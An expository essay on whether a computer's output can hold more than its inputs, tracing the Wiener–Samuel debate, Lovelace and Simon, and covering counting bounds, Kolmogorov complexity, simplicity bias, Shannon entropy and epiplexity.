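# Whether a computation's output can contain more than its inputs

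## The claim that nothing comes out of a computer that was not put in

The containment claim is the view that a computation's output contains nothing that was not already in its inputs. In everyday speech, people say that computers do what programmers tell them to do, so somebody must have put in whatever comes out. The remark is older than the electronic computer. People have used it for two different purposes, to deny that machines can be original and to assure the public that machines will stay under control.

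Critics of the claim cite programs whose results surprised their designers. Some use evolutionary search, which varies and selects candidate designs over many rounds. Others use dimensionality reduction, which summarizes a large table of measurements in a few dimensions, or draw conclusions from an ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations with axioms. Whether these examples refute the claim depends on what it means for an output to be "in" the inputs, which people in the debate often understand differently.

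### The exchange in *Science*, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (May 1960), he described the claim that nothing comes out of a computer that was not put in as an attitude of the man in the street, and rejected it outright. He objected that people used the claim to deny machines any originality, and then to infer that a man-made machine must stay subject to man, open at any moment to interference or a change of policy. Because of that inference, many had laughed at the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of mankind. Wiener argued that machines do overcome some of their designers' limitations, and that this can make them both effective and dangerous.

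He conceded that perhaps people cannot, in principle, build a machine whose behaviour they could never understand. But he worried that a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it did.

Wiener's example was the checkers machines that programmers at IBM had built, which learned from the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, these machines played markedly better than the person who had programmed them. Wiener concluded that their maker no longer had completely effective control over them. He also thought they showed originality, both in their tactics, which could be unforeseen, and in the detailed weights they gave to different features of the game.

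The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, disagreed in a reply published in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", except when it occasionally malfunctions. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion and human action is as mechanical as the machine's.

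So the man whose program had beaten him defended the containment claim, with full knowledge of the case that was supposed to refute it.

### What Samuel put into the checkers program

The program looked ahead from the current position, generating its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. It scored the position at the end of each line with a weighted sum of board features. Then it worked backwards, assuming each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best resulting score. The quality of its play depended almost entirely on the weights, because a feature with the wrong weight or sign would lead the program towards bad positions.

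*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned to play checkers better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. Samuel gave it the rules, a "sense of direction", and a redundant and incomplete list of parameters that people thought were relevant to the game. He did not know the right weights for these parameters, and he left their signs and relative weights unspecified.

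Readers' annotations to Samuel's paper on the website Fermat's Library describe two ways the program learned. In rote learning, it stored some 53,000 positions it had met, along with their computed scores, so that a later search could reuse a score and in effect look further ahead. In learning by generalization, two versions of the program played each other. Version A adjusted its weights after every move, while version B kept its weights for the whole game. If A won, B copied A's weights. If A lost, the program changed A's weights at random and the two played again. Rote learning helped most in openings and endings. Generalization produced a good middle game, and strong amateurs called the resulting program tricky but beatable.

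Beating its programmer did not prove much about the program's skill. Samuel reported a much better program in a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, but it still could not outplay checkers masters. Wiener himself noted that the learning machines were clumsy in the end game because they kept to one strategy from the first move to the last.

The program's skill, however, hardly matters to whether Samuel could foresee its moves. It is enough that the program beat him. If he could have told at the board which move it would choose in any position, he could have made that move himself and played as well as the program did. He could not play that well, so he could not have predicted its choice in every position. With the final weights, a pencil and a great deal of time, he could have worked out any single move, which is the "sooner or later" that Wiener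 conceded.

Neither Samuel nor Wiener disputed that Samuel wrote the procedure that adjusted the weights, or that the procedure found weights he did not have. Samuel called the result derived from what he had put in, and Wiener called it original.

### Lovelace's sentence

The containment claim is usually traced to a sentence by Ada Lovelace from 1843. She had translated a memoir on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished, and added long notes of her own (reprinted in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology). She opens Note G by warning against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers. She wrote that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. In her view, it can follow analysis but cannot anticipate any analytical truth, and its job is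 to help people use what they already know.

This statement is narrower than the one Samuel defended. A person can know how to order a result without knowing the result. In her main example in the same note, Lovelace set out how the engine would compute the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that appears throughout mathematical analysis. Twenty-five operation cards, reused with a recurring set of cards that select the columns to work on, are enough to compute every number in the sequence. Someone who punches those cards has ordered the thousandth Bernoulli number, very probably without knowing what it is.

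Lovelace saw this at the end of Note F, where she remarked that one could invent laws for series arbitrarily, set the engine to work on them, and get numerical results "which we might not otherwise have thought of obtaining". She expected little from this and ranked it as a philosophical amusement. Just before, she had given a more practical example, in which experts had the theory but could not reliably work out what followed from it. Astronomers had published several calculations of about 295 coefficients describing disturbances in the moon's motion. Fourteen of the coefficients differed in sign from one calculation to another, and of the rest only 101 agreed exactly. Some of the disagreement could have come from the observations, but she thought slips in the calculation were the more usual cause, and the engine would remove those.

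Lovelace denied that the Analytical Engine originates anything, but she accepted that it could tell its users things they did not know. In 1950, Alan Turing answered her denial by saying that machines had surprised him.

### Simon's two assertions

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Herbert Simon (1996), an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, asked how we could ever learn anything new from a simulation. People often reply that a simulation is no better than the assumptions built into it, and that a computer can do only what its programmers program it to do. Simon thought both assertions were true, but he also thought that we learn things from simulations anyway, and he gave two reasons.

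The obvious reason a computer can tell us something new is that the consequences of what we put into it are hard to find. All correct reasoning is "a grand system of tautologies", Simon wrote, but only God can make direct use of that fact, and everyone else has to work out the consequences slowly and with mistakes. In weather forecasting, for example, meteorologists already know the right equations for each small patch of atmosphere, though Simon admitted that this was a simplification. They need a computer because vast numbers of variables interact from complicated starting conditions. In principle the job is the same as solving two simultaneous equations by algebra, only much larger.

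Simon's other reason concerns systems whose parts nobody understands well. Simulating them can still be informative, because people usually want to know only a few properties of the whole, and those often depend on how the parts fit together and hardly at all on what the parts are. His example was John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable components. The theory requires only how often a component fails and how the components connect, so it applies equally to relays, transistors and neurons.

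Simon extended the point to computers themselves. When engineers began to design time-sharing systems, which let many users work on one machine at once, they had only fragments of theory to guide them. Most early designs had serious deficiencies, and most predictions of performance were badly wrong, even though people had specified every instruction in the systems. So the engineers built the systems, observed how they behaved and revised them.

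Simon also gave a contrasting example, the Moniac, a hydraulic model of a Keynesian economy that used liquid to represent money. The economist A. W. Phillips built and ran it, and it was useful for teaching. But in Simon's judgement, economists could learn nothing from it that they could not easily get from simple mathematical versions of the same theory. So whether a computation teaches its makers something beyond the assumptions they gave it depends on how hard the consequences of those assumptions are to work out by other means.

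### The argument in four steps

Behind the remark that nothing comes out which nobody put in there is an argument, and the participants seldom spell it out. It goes something like this:

1. The inputs fix the output.
2. Whatever the inputs fix adds nothing to them.
3. So the output contains nothing new.
4. So whoever supplied the inputs can foresee the output.

Whether Step 1 is true depends on what counts as an input. If only the program counts, the step is false for any program that reads anything. For example, the same checkers program will play different games against different opponents. The step is true if "inputs" means everything that fixes the output: the program, the data, the random numbers, and whatever the program receives while it runs. A program that asks the user for a number, rolls a simulated die and prints the sum then has three inputs: its own text, the user's number and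 the roll. If the machine works properly (Samuel makes an exception for malfunctions), these inputs fix the output by definition.

The wide definition causes a problem at step 4, because "whoever supplied the inputs" is now often several parties, none of whom held all the inputs before the run. Samuel supplied the rules and the features, a human opponent supplied moves, and the random changes to the weights came from chance. Self-play is a fairer test of the claim, because nearly all the inputs then came from Samuel.

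Most of the argument depends on step 2, though it looks harmless. The expression 17 × 23 fixes the number 391, so 391 adds nothing to it logically, but someone who has not done the multiplication still learns something from the answer. Simon's remark about tautologies is consistent with both points. Step 3 is ambiguous for the same reason, because "contains nothing new" can mean that the output follows from the inputs or that nobody learns anything from it.

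The move from step 3 to step 4 relies on the unstated premise that a person who has the inputs also has whatever is in them. Something close to this was true for the Moniac, but the premise is false for the weather and was false for Samuel at the checkers board.

Samuel's denial that machines have intentions of their own rests on step 3. If every intention a machine seems to have is the programmer's, or follows from the programmer's by the programmer's rules, then the machine has produced no new intention. Samuel can say this without claiming to have foreseen any of the machine's moves, and in his phrase about subsidiary intentions he more or less admits that he had not.

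Samuel's reassurance needs more than step 3. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field neither a myth nor a threat to man, and in comments written two decades later Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. But even if a machine's intentions derive from ours, we can conclude that it is no threat only if we know what derives from ours, and that takes step 4 or some substitute for it. Wiener's cases show why. In one, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns strategy from a war game whose rules for victory do not match what the country wants, and it wins on points but sacrifices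 the nation's survival. In both cases somebody put in everything that came out, so Samuel could accept that these harms would occur and still keep step 3.

A more modest reassurance does not depend on foresight. In drafts he sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) quoted with approval an earlier, calmer statement by Wiener. Wiener had written in 1952 that the dangers of the machine came from our own stupidities and shortcomings, not from any independent will. Samuel complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". Step 3 is enough to support this point about blame and malice, but it does not show how large the failings might be or whether anyone will notice them in time.

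Wiener attacked step 4. He said that he rejected the whole attitude, but his evidence of originality was that the program's tactics were unforeseen and that it beat its programmer, and both concern what the programmer could tell in advance. He conceded that people may in principle comprehend any machine they build, sooner or later, which leaves step 3 largely unchallenged. Samuel could have been right that everything the program did followed from what he gave it, even if Wiener was also right that this gave Samuel no advance knowledge and less control than he supposed. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had already asked, in 1952, whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer.

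### Output spaces and reachable outputs

Talk of what can "come out" of a computer also conflates the outputs that a format allows with the outputs that a particular program will ever produce.

The output space is every output that the format allows. A display with three decimal digits has an output space of 1,000 numbers, from 000 to 999. The reachable outputs are those that a given program would produce for at least one input it accepts. If the program behind the display accepts a whole number from 0 to 31 and shows its square, it has 32 reachable outputs, the squares from 0 to 961, and the other 968 numbers never appear. Replacing the program can change the reachable outputs but not the output space.

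An output space is closed if a stated format or encoding fixes the possible outputs before the run, even if nobody could list them. The three-digit display is closed and easy to list. Checkers is also closed, because the board and rules determine which positions can occur, but the annotations to Samuel's paper give the number of positions as roughly 500 billion billion, which was too many to list in 1959. A closed space can therefore contain many surprising outputs, such as legal checkers positions that a player has never thought of.

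An output space is open if the system itself or its surroundings can add new kinds of output during the run. For example, a drawing program that accepts add-ons while it is running might at first save only pictures. If a user then installs an add-on for sound, the program can also save recordings, which its original format could not express. Pictures and recordings are both strings of bits on the same disk, however, and the possible strings were there from the beginning, so "open" and "closed" apply to a system only under a particular description of its outputs. These are working definitions, since the literature has no settled definition of either word in this use.

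### Five senses of "contained"

According to steps 2 and 3 of the argument, the output adds nothing that the inputs don't already contain. This claim could mean at least five things, and it can be true of an output in one sense but false in another.

- By count, the inputs contain the outputs if the program has no more reachable outputs than it has admissible inputs.
- By description length, the inputs contain an output if the shortest program that prints it is no longer than the inputs, give or take a small fixed allowance.
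- By logical consequence, the inputs contain an output if it follows from them by valid deduction, as a theorem follows from axioms.
- By concepts, the inputs contain an output if their vocabulary is already enough to state it, without any new term or category.
- By foresight, the inputs contain an output if whoever supplied them could have said, before the run, what the output would be.

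## How the number of possible outputs depends on the size of the input

Counting the possible outputs is the easiest way to settle whether a computation's output can contain more than its inputs. A short proof covers every deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input.

### The counting bound

A fixed program cannot have more reachable outputs than admissible inputs, because each reachable output needs at least one admissible input that produces it, and no input produces two different outputs. There may be far fewer outputs than inputs, since several inputs can produce the same output. For example, a program that ignores its input and prints "hello" has only one reachable output, however many inputs it accepts.

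If a program seems to break the bound, somebody has left some of its inputs out of the count, such as the random numbers.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible texts of exactly 1,000 tokens and 10^50 possible prompts of exactly 10 tokens. A model that always picks the token it scores highest gives one output per prompt, so it can produce at most 10^50 of the 10^5000 texts in answer to those prompts.

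Models usually pick tokens partly at random, which raises the bound. The random numbers typically come from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short starting number (the seed) into a long stream of random-looking numbers. A 64-bit seed has 2^64 possible values, about 1.8 × 10^19, so prompt and seed together allow at most 1.8 × 10^69 texts. The length of the stream makes no difference, because the seed fixes all of it. The model may well assign every text a probability above zero, but these prompts and seeds can produce at most about one text in 5 × 10^4930.

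Nobody could list the reachable texts either. A machine that printed a billion billion of them every second would need up to 1.8 × 10^51 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. We know from the bound that nearly all texts are unreachable, but not which ones.

The bound would reach the full 10^5000 only if there were as many possible inputs as texts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would allow that many, and so would about 16,600 independent coin flips. Even then, the program might not produce every text, because it could give the same output for many different inputs.

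An image classifier, by contrast, has far more possible inputs than outputs. Suppose it reads a million values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and prints either "cat" or "no cat". It has about 10^2,408,240 possible inputs and two possible outputs. Knowing the two outputs doesn't help anyone predict which label a particular photograph will get. That depends on how the classifier divides the images between the labels, and there are 2 to the power 10^2,408,240 ways to divide them. A program that reads a whole number and prints whether it is prime also has only two possible outputs, but few people could do its job by hand for large numbers.

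So when we count possible outputs, the containment claim is true of every deterministic program, but the reason has little to do with being able to predict the output. Whether a program has two reachable outputs or too many to list, it can be hard to predict which one it will produce.

### Variety in a closed system

W. Ross Ashby, the cyberneticist who had asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, applied the same counting to machines that run for many steps. He called the number of distinct elements in a set its "variety". He showed that variety cannot grow under a transformation that is single-valued (each state leads to exactly one next state) and closed (the next state is always one of the states already under consideration).

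Consider a machine whose states are the ten digits. At each step it squares its digit and keeps the last digit of the result, so 7 becomes 9 because 7 × 7 = 49. If ten copies of the machine start in different states, they occupy only six states after one step (0, 1, 4, 5, 6 and 9), because 3 and 7 both lead to 9 and three other pairs merge in the same way. Copies that have reached the same state can never separate again. After two steps the copies occupy four states (0, 1, 5 and 6), and the number stays at four because each of these states leads to itself.

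Random numbers can increase the number of possible states. Suppose a single copy starts at 2, and at each step it applies the same rule and then adds 1 if a coin lands heads (9 plus 1 goes back to 0). The machine could be in two states after one step, three after two steps, and five after three. A user who presses one of two keys at each step would have the same effect. In Samuel's checkers program, random changes to the losing version's weights added variety in this way.

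None of this contradicts Ashby or the counting bound. If we leave the coin out, the rule is no longer single-valued, because one state can lead to either of two states. If we count the coin as an input, three flips give eight possible inputs, so the machine's five possible states are within the bound.

Ashby's result is about the alternatives open at a single moment. A deterministic machine can still pass through many states over time, as a simple counter does.

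### Kolmogorov complexity and what a function can add

Each possible output adds one to the count, however long its shortest description is. A string of a million zeros counts the same as a record of a million coin flips, although the zeros can be described in a few words and the flips usually take a million bits.

Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) contrasts it with Shannon entropy, which is a property of a random source rather than of any individual message.

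K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x, depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. As Grünwald and Vitányi explain, one can write a compiler from Java to LISP and another from LISP to Java. Each has a fixed length, so the complexities of any string in the two languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits. This difference is negligible for long strings but can outweigh every other factor for short ones. More seriously, no program can compute K(x) for every x. Finding a program that prints x proves that K(x) is at most that program's length, but there is no general method for proving that no shorter program exists.

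Now suppose a computer applies a function f to x. How complex can the result be? The answer is

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant that depends on neither x nor f. To prove it, we only have to build one program that prints f(x) and measure it:

1. Take the shortest program for f, which has K(f) bits.
2. Put the shortest program for x after it, which has K(x) bits.
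3. In front of both, put a fixed instruction of c bits: run the program for x, feed what it prints to the program for f, print the result and halt.

The combined program prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer. The proof assumes that the computer can tell where one program ends and the next begins. The usual definition of K guarantees this by admitting only sets of programs in which none is the beginning of another. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, proves the inequality for an older version of the measure without that restriction. There, the combined program needs some extra bits to mark the boundary, about twice the logarithm of the length of the program for f. (Logarithms here are to base 2, so log n is roughly the number of bits it takes to write n.)

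If content is measured by description length, it is a theorem that the output of a deterministic program that halts contains no more than its inputs, provided that the program counts as one of them. The inequality gives only an upper bound, so f(x) can be much simpler than x, for example when f erases everything.

The theorem implies little about what people can see in an output, as the digits of pi show. A fixed program can print the first n binary digits of pi for any n it is given. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, supplying n takes at most about log n + 2 log log n + 1 bits, which is about 30 bits for a million digits. The complexity of the first million digits is therefore at most about 30 bits plus the length of a short program. Yet someone who saw the digits without being told their source would probably take them for the results of coin flips.

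There are few short programs, so few strings can have one. The share of n-bit strings with complexity m or less is at most 2^(m − n). So at most about one string in a million has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, and a record of a million real coin flips will almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

Grünwald and Vitányi use this to point out that coin flips can produce long strings whose complexity is at least half their length, while a deterministic program given only the length can't. If a fixed program receives only the length n, the complexity of its output is at most about log n plus a constant, which is far less than n/2 for large n. Flipping a coin n times produces a suitable string with overwhelming probability. The inequality still holds if the flips count as part of x, because the complexity of x then includes theirs.

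### Picking one string out of all of them

A very short program can print every string of n bits in order. For n = 3 it prints 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. The fixed program and the number n are enough to describe the whole list. For n = 1,000, specifying n adds about 18 bits to the program, although the list has about 10^301 entries and no computer will ever finish printing it.

Most entries on the list are far more complex than the list itself. At most about one in a thousand has complexity 990 or less. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the program's output is the whole list, which is simple. Getting one particular string from it requires specifying which one, for instance by its position, which is a number of up to 1,000 bits. If the numbering starts at zero, the position written in binary is the string. Picking out a typical string of n bits takes about n bits, as many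 as writing it down.

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, call it a well-known result that a set can be much less complex than a typical member. A set can also be much less complex than one of its subsets. Adriaans (2021), in *Differential information theory*, takes the set of all numbers below n, which needs only about log n bits to describe, and selects half of them at random. The selected half and the remaining half each need nearly n bits, or about 995 bits when n = 1,000. The full set then needs only about 10 bits plus a constant.

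A simple program can list all 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens, including every essay and proof that fits in that length. People sometimes defend the containment claim by saying that every possible output was "already there" in the output space, and in this sense it was. But the program's author hasn't written any of the essays, and a reader who wanted a good one would need nearly as many bits to locate it in the list as to write it out.

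### What a long run can add

A deterministic program that runs for a long time can build up complexity only very slowly. A run of t steps adds at most about log t bits.

A machine's state after t steps depends only on its starting state and t. A description of the starting state, the number t and a fixed program that simulates the machine are therefore enough to describe the later state. Writing down t takes about log t bits, so t steps can add only about that much information. In Gács's notes this bound follows from his inequality for functions of two strings, with some smaller terms for marking where one description ends. A million steps can add about 20 bits, and a trillion steps about 40. A machine can destroy information much faster. Adriaans points out that a machine which overwrites a random string with blanks can remove one bit at every step.

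The log t bits specify when someone looks at the output, so they don't really come from the machine. If the program halts by itself, t doesn't have to be supplied, because "run it until it stops" is enough. The final output can then contain only a constant amount more information than the starting description. Adriaans puts this constant at one bit, which records that the run has finished.

In one of his examples, a program writes 2^k ones and then stops. The finished string is easy to describe because k determines it. But while the program runs, the number of ones on the tape passes through every value up to 2^k, and most of those values take about k bits to specify. The tape is therefore more complex in the middle of the run than at the end. Similarly, someone can stop the program that prints all n-bit strings right after it prints any string they choose, but specifying when to stop takes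 about n bits.

### Which outputs most inputs lead to

The counting bound limits how many outputs a program can reach, but it doesn't show how the inputs are spread over them. If we choose an input at random, many programs are much more likely to produce some of their reachable outputs than others.

The classical result here concerns a universal machine, one that can run any program, fed with random bits. The probability that it prints x is 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, so each additional bit of complexity roughly halves it. Dingle and colleagues wanted a version for the ordinary maps of science and engineering, which take a finite set of inputs to outputs and always finish. (A map is just a rule that assigns an output to each input.)

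They start from the same trick as the list of all strings. Someone who has the map f and the size n of the input space can run every input and work out the probability P(x) of each output. They can then give frequent outputs short codewords and rare outputs long ones, much as Morse code does with letters. Standard methods give x a codeword of about −log P(x) bits. The codeword is a description of x, so the complexity of x for someone who already has f and n, written K(x | f, n), can't be much longer than that. Rearranged, this gives

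P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | f, n) + c).

A probable output must therefore be simple to describe given the map. If the map is itself simple, knowing it shortens the description by only a few bits, so the output must be simple to describe even without it.

Since K can't be computed, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate K̃(x), based on how well a standard compression method shrinks x. Their working bound is

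P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. They estimate a as the logarithm of the number of outputs divided by the largest complexity among them, and they take b to be about zero unless sampled data suggest otherwise. Unlike the bound before it, this one is partly a conjecture, because the constants that the proof ignores are negligible only for very complex outputs. They call the pattern simplicity bias.

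They expect this bias under five conditions. The map must be simple compared with its outputs, and it must have many possible outputs and far more possible inputs. It must be nonlinear, because linear maps favour no output over another. Finally, it must not produce many outputs like the digits of pi, whose simplicity compression programs cannot detect.

Dingle and colleagues tested the bound on several very different systems. One was the folding of RNA, where the input is a sequence of 55 chemical letters and the output is the pattern in which they bond. Another was a set of equations for a cell's daily rhythm, with the output recorded as a string of rises and falls. They also tested it on a model of trading decisions and a set of rewriting rules that draw plant-like shapes. In all of them, half of the inputs produced only a small fraction of the outputs.

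| Map | Inputs | Outputs | Share of outputs that receive half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 1.3 × 10^33 sequences | about 10^13 structures | under 0.1% |
| Daily rhythm of a cell | 3.5 × 10^13 parameter settings | 50-bit strings | 2% |
| Trading model | random noise over 40 time steps | 40-bit strings | 0.6% |
| Plant-like shapes | rules of up to 9 symbols | branching trees | 3% |
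| Random 32 × 32 matrix | 4.3 × 10^9 bit strings | 32-bit strings | under 0.1% |

In the first four systems, the favoured outputs were simple, and the upper bound on an output's probability fell with complexity at roughly the predicted rate. For RNA, a was 0.32, so 10 more units of estimated complexity lower that bound by a factor of about nine.

The random matrix map was a deliberate counterexample. It multiplies the input by a table of 1,024 entries, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1, and turns every result into a 0 or a 1 according to its sign. It is as strongly biased towards a few outputs as RNA folding is, but those outputs are no simpler than the rest. Because the table itself is complex, it can make even a complex string a common output. When Dingle and colleagues instead built matrices by repeatedly shifting a single row by one place, the bias towards simplicity appeared only if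 that row was very simple. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) makes the general point that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any link between an output's probability and its complexity can disappear.

Even where the bias holds, a simple output is more likely than a complex one only if its probability is near the ceiling, and many outputs fall well below it. Complex outputs can also be so numerous that together they occur more often than the simple ones.

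In 2018, it was an open question why some outputs are rare even though they are simple. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) partly answers it with tests on short RNA sequences, a simple kind of automaton and a perceptron (a one-layer neural network) whose weights served as the input. The further an output's probability fell below the ceiling, the simpler the inputs that produced it. Simple inputs are scarce, so a randomly chosen input seldom produces such an output.

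Later work has also looked for the bias outside small mathematical models. *A Note on A Priori Forecasting and Simplicity Bias in Time Series* (2022) reports it in World Bank data from several sectors, where the predicted ceiling described the observed frequencies quite well. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists protein structures and deep neural networks among the systems where researchers have found it. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* acknowledges that there is still no full account of which systems will show it.

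Someone who knows that a map meets the conditions for simplicity bias can guess, without running it, that the simpler of two possible outputs is more likely. This guess assumes that inputs are chosen at random. The software that Dingle and colleagues used to fold RNA also works in reverse, searching for sequences that fold into a given structure. A person who wants a rare, complicated structure can use it to look for a suitable sequence directly, and the odds for random sequences then no longer apply.

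## Whether computation can create information

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single string. An older measure, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, applies to random sources and leads to a similar limit on what a program can add. Both limits assume an observer with unlimited time to compute. People and programs can carry out only a limited number of steps, and for such bounded observers the limits can fail.

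### Shannon entropy

Shannon measured how surprising an outcome is by log 1/P, where P is the outcome's probability. A fair coin that lands heads gives 1 bit of surprise, and a particular card from a pack of 32 gives 5. The entropy of a random variable X is its average surprise:

H(X) = the sum, over all values x, of P(x) log 1/P(x).

Someone who has to report the outcomes of X to another person needs at least this many bits on average.

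If f is a deterministic function, then H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). The proof takes three steps:

1. The probability of the output f(x) is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that lead to it. Since x is one of them, the sum is at least P(x).
2. A more probable outcome is less surprising, so f(x) is at most as surprising as x.
3. This holds for every x, so it also holds for the averages, which are H(f(X)) and H(X).

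For example, a roll of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If a program prints only whether the roll was odd or even, its output has an entropy of 1 bit. A program that prints the square of the roll keeps all 2.58 bits, because the six squares are all different.

A deterministic program cannot turn 64 coin flips into an output with more than 64 bits of entropy, however long it runs or however much it prints. This limit concerns only random quantities. The thousandth Bernoulli number, which the Analytical Engine could have computed using Lovelace's cards, has zero entropy both before and after anyone computes it, so someone can learn the number from the engine without any increase in Shannon entropy.

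### The data processing inequality

The second limit concerns information about something in particular. The mutual information between a source W and some data X is

I(W; X) = H(W) − H(W | X),

where H(W | X) is the average entropy that W still has for someone who knows X. The data processing inequality applies when somebody computes Y from X without any other access to W. In that case I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X), even if the computation uses random numbers.

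*Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (Noël, 2026) gives the example of a sender, Alice, who passes one of three equally likely messages to Bob. One channel flips a coin and combines the result with the message so that Bob can recover both. Alice sends about 1.58 bits and Bob receives 2.58. The channel has created information, but the extra bit is only about the coin flip. Another channel delivers the first message unchanged and merges the other two into one. Bob then gets only 0.92 bits of information about Alice's message, and nothing he does later can recover the rest.

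Experimental physicists face the same limit when they decide which measurements a detector makes and which collisions it records. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) calls this stage largely irreversible, because later analysis cannot recover information that the detector did not capture.

The inequality also seems to count against synthetic data, which are training data that a program generates. Suppose a company trains a language model on text that people wrote, then uses it to write training text for the next one. The new text can't carry more information about the world than the original text and whatever else went into producing it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add that the company would normally sample text with a pseudorandom generator, which makes the whole process deterministic. By the first inequality,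 the total entropy can't grow either. Yet they cite several studies in which synthetic data improved models.

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human examples. Finzi and colleagues note that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and that a short program can also implement the training algorithm. Training produced a neural network with tens of millions of parameters that played better than any human. According to Finzi and colleagues, the network had extracted openings, tactics and the relative values of pieces in different positions, and its weights held megabytes of information.

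The file size somewhat overstates the amount of information in the weights, since many different sets of weights would play equally well. But by the classical measures, the weights contain very little information. The training program and its random seed together describe the final weights, so the weights' Kolmogorov complexity is at most the length of that description plus a constant. Their Shannon entropy is at most that of the seed.

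Both results are correct, and they are enough for an observer with unlimited time. That observer doesn't need AlphaZero's weights because they could run minimax, a short program that plays perfectly by working backwards from every way the game can end. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the board, so minimax would take too long to finish in practice. Finzi and colleagues conclude that for an observer with limited computation, a description of AlphaZero's algorithm differs from the result of running it for thousands of hours on specialised chips.

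### Random numbers from a short seed

Cryptographers have worked with bounded observers for decades. They require a pseudorandom generator to turn a seed of k random bits into a longer string of n bits that no efficient test can tell from n coin flips. A test is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input's length.

More exactly, let D be any efficient test that prints 1 or 0. The probability that D prints 1 must be nearly the same whether it is given the output of G on a random seed or real coin flips. The difference may be at most ε(k), which must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on as the seed length k grows. No efficient method can then predict the next bit of the output noticeably better than guessing, because such a method could be used as a test to distinguish the output from coin flips.

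For example, let k be 128 and n a million. An observer with unlimited time can recognise the output by running G on every seed and checking whether any of them produces the string. But there are about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need roughly 800 times the age of the universe to try them all.

Programmers can safely use such numbers in place of coin flips for almost any purpose. If a sorting program that makes random choices ran noticeably slower on the output of G than on real coin flips, its running time would be an efficient test for telling the two apart, and by definition no such test exists. JAX, a library for numerical computing, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

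Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that such functions exist.

### Dividing a description into structure and noise

The n-bit output of G has a Shannon entropy of at most k bits, the length of the seed, and its Kolmogorov complexity is also at most about k. But a computationally bounded observer without the seed can predict the output no better than n coin flips, so a measure of information for that observer should be close to n.

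Even with a time limit, Kolmogorov complexity does not count the output of a pseudorandom generator G as containing much more information than its seed. G is fast, so G and the seed together are still a short description from which the output can be computed quickly. Finzi and colleagues instead ask for a program that predicts the output without having the seed.

Their definition starts from a model P, a program that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and draw random strings with those probabilities. Someone could use P to describe data from a source X in two parts. The first part is the program itself, which takes |P| bits. The second part identifies the actual data with the help of the program's probabilities, which takes log 1/P(X) bits. Among all the programs that meet the time limit, let P* be the one with the smallest expected total,

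|P| + the average of log 1/P(X).

The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X). The average of log 1/P*(X) is the time-bounded entropy, written H_T(X). Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with T steps can extract, and time-bounded entropy is meant to capture what remains unpredictable to that observer.

A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity, since a very short program gives every string the same probability, but their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A string that alternates 0 and 1 is low on both. For the output of a pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is greater than n − 2 − nε(k), which is almost the maximum, and that the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε(k). The seed's time-bounded entropy is about k, so a deterministic program has raised time-bounded entropy to about n, which it could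 not do with Shannon entropy.

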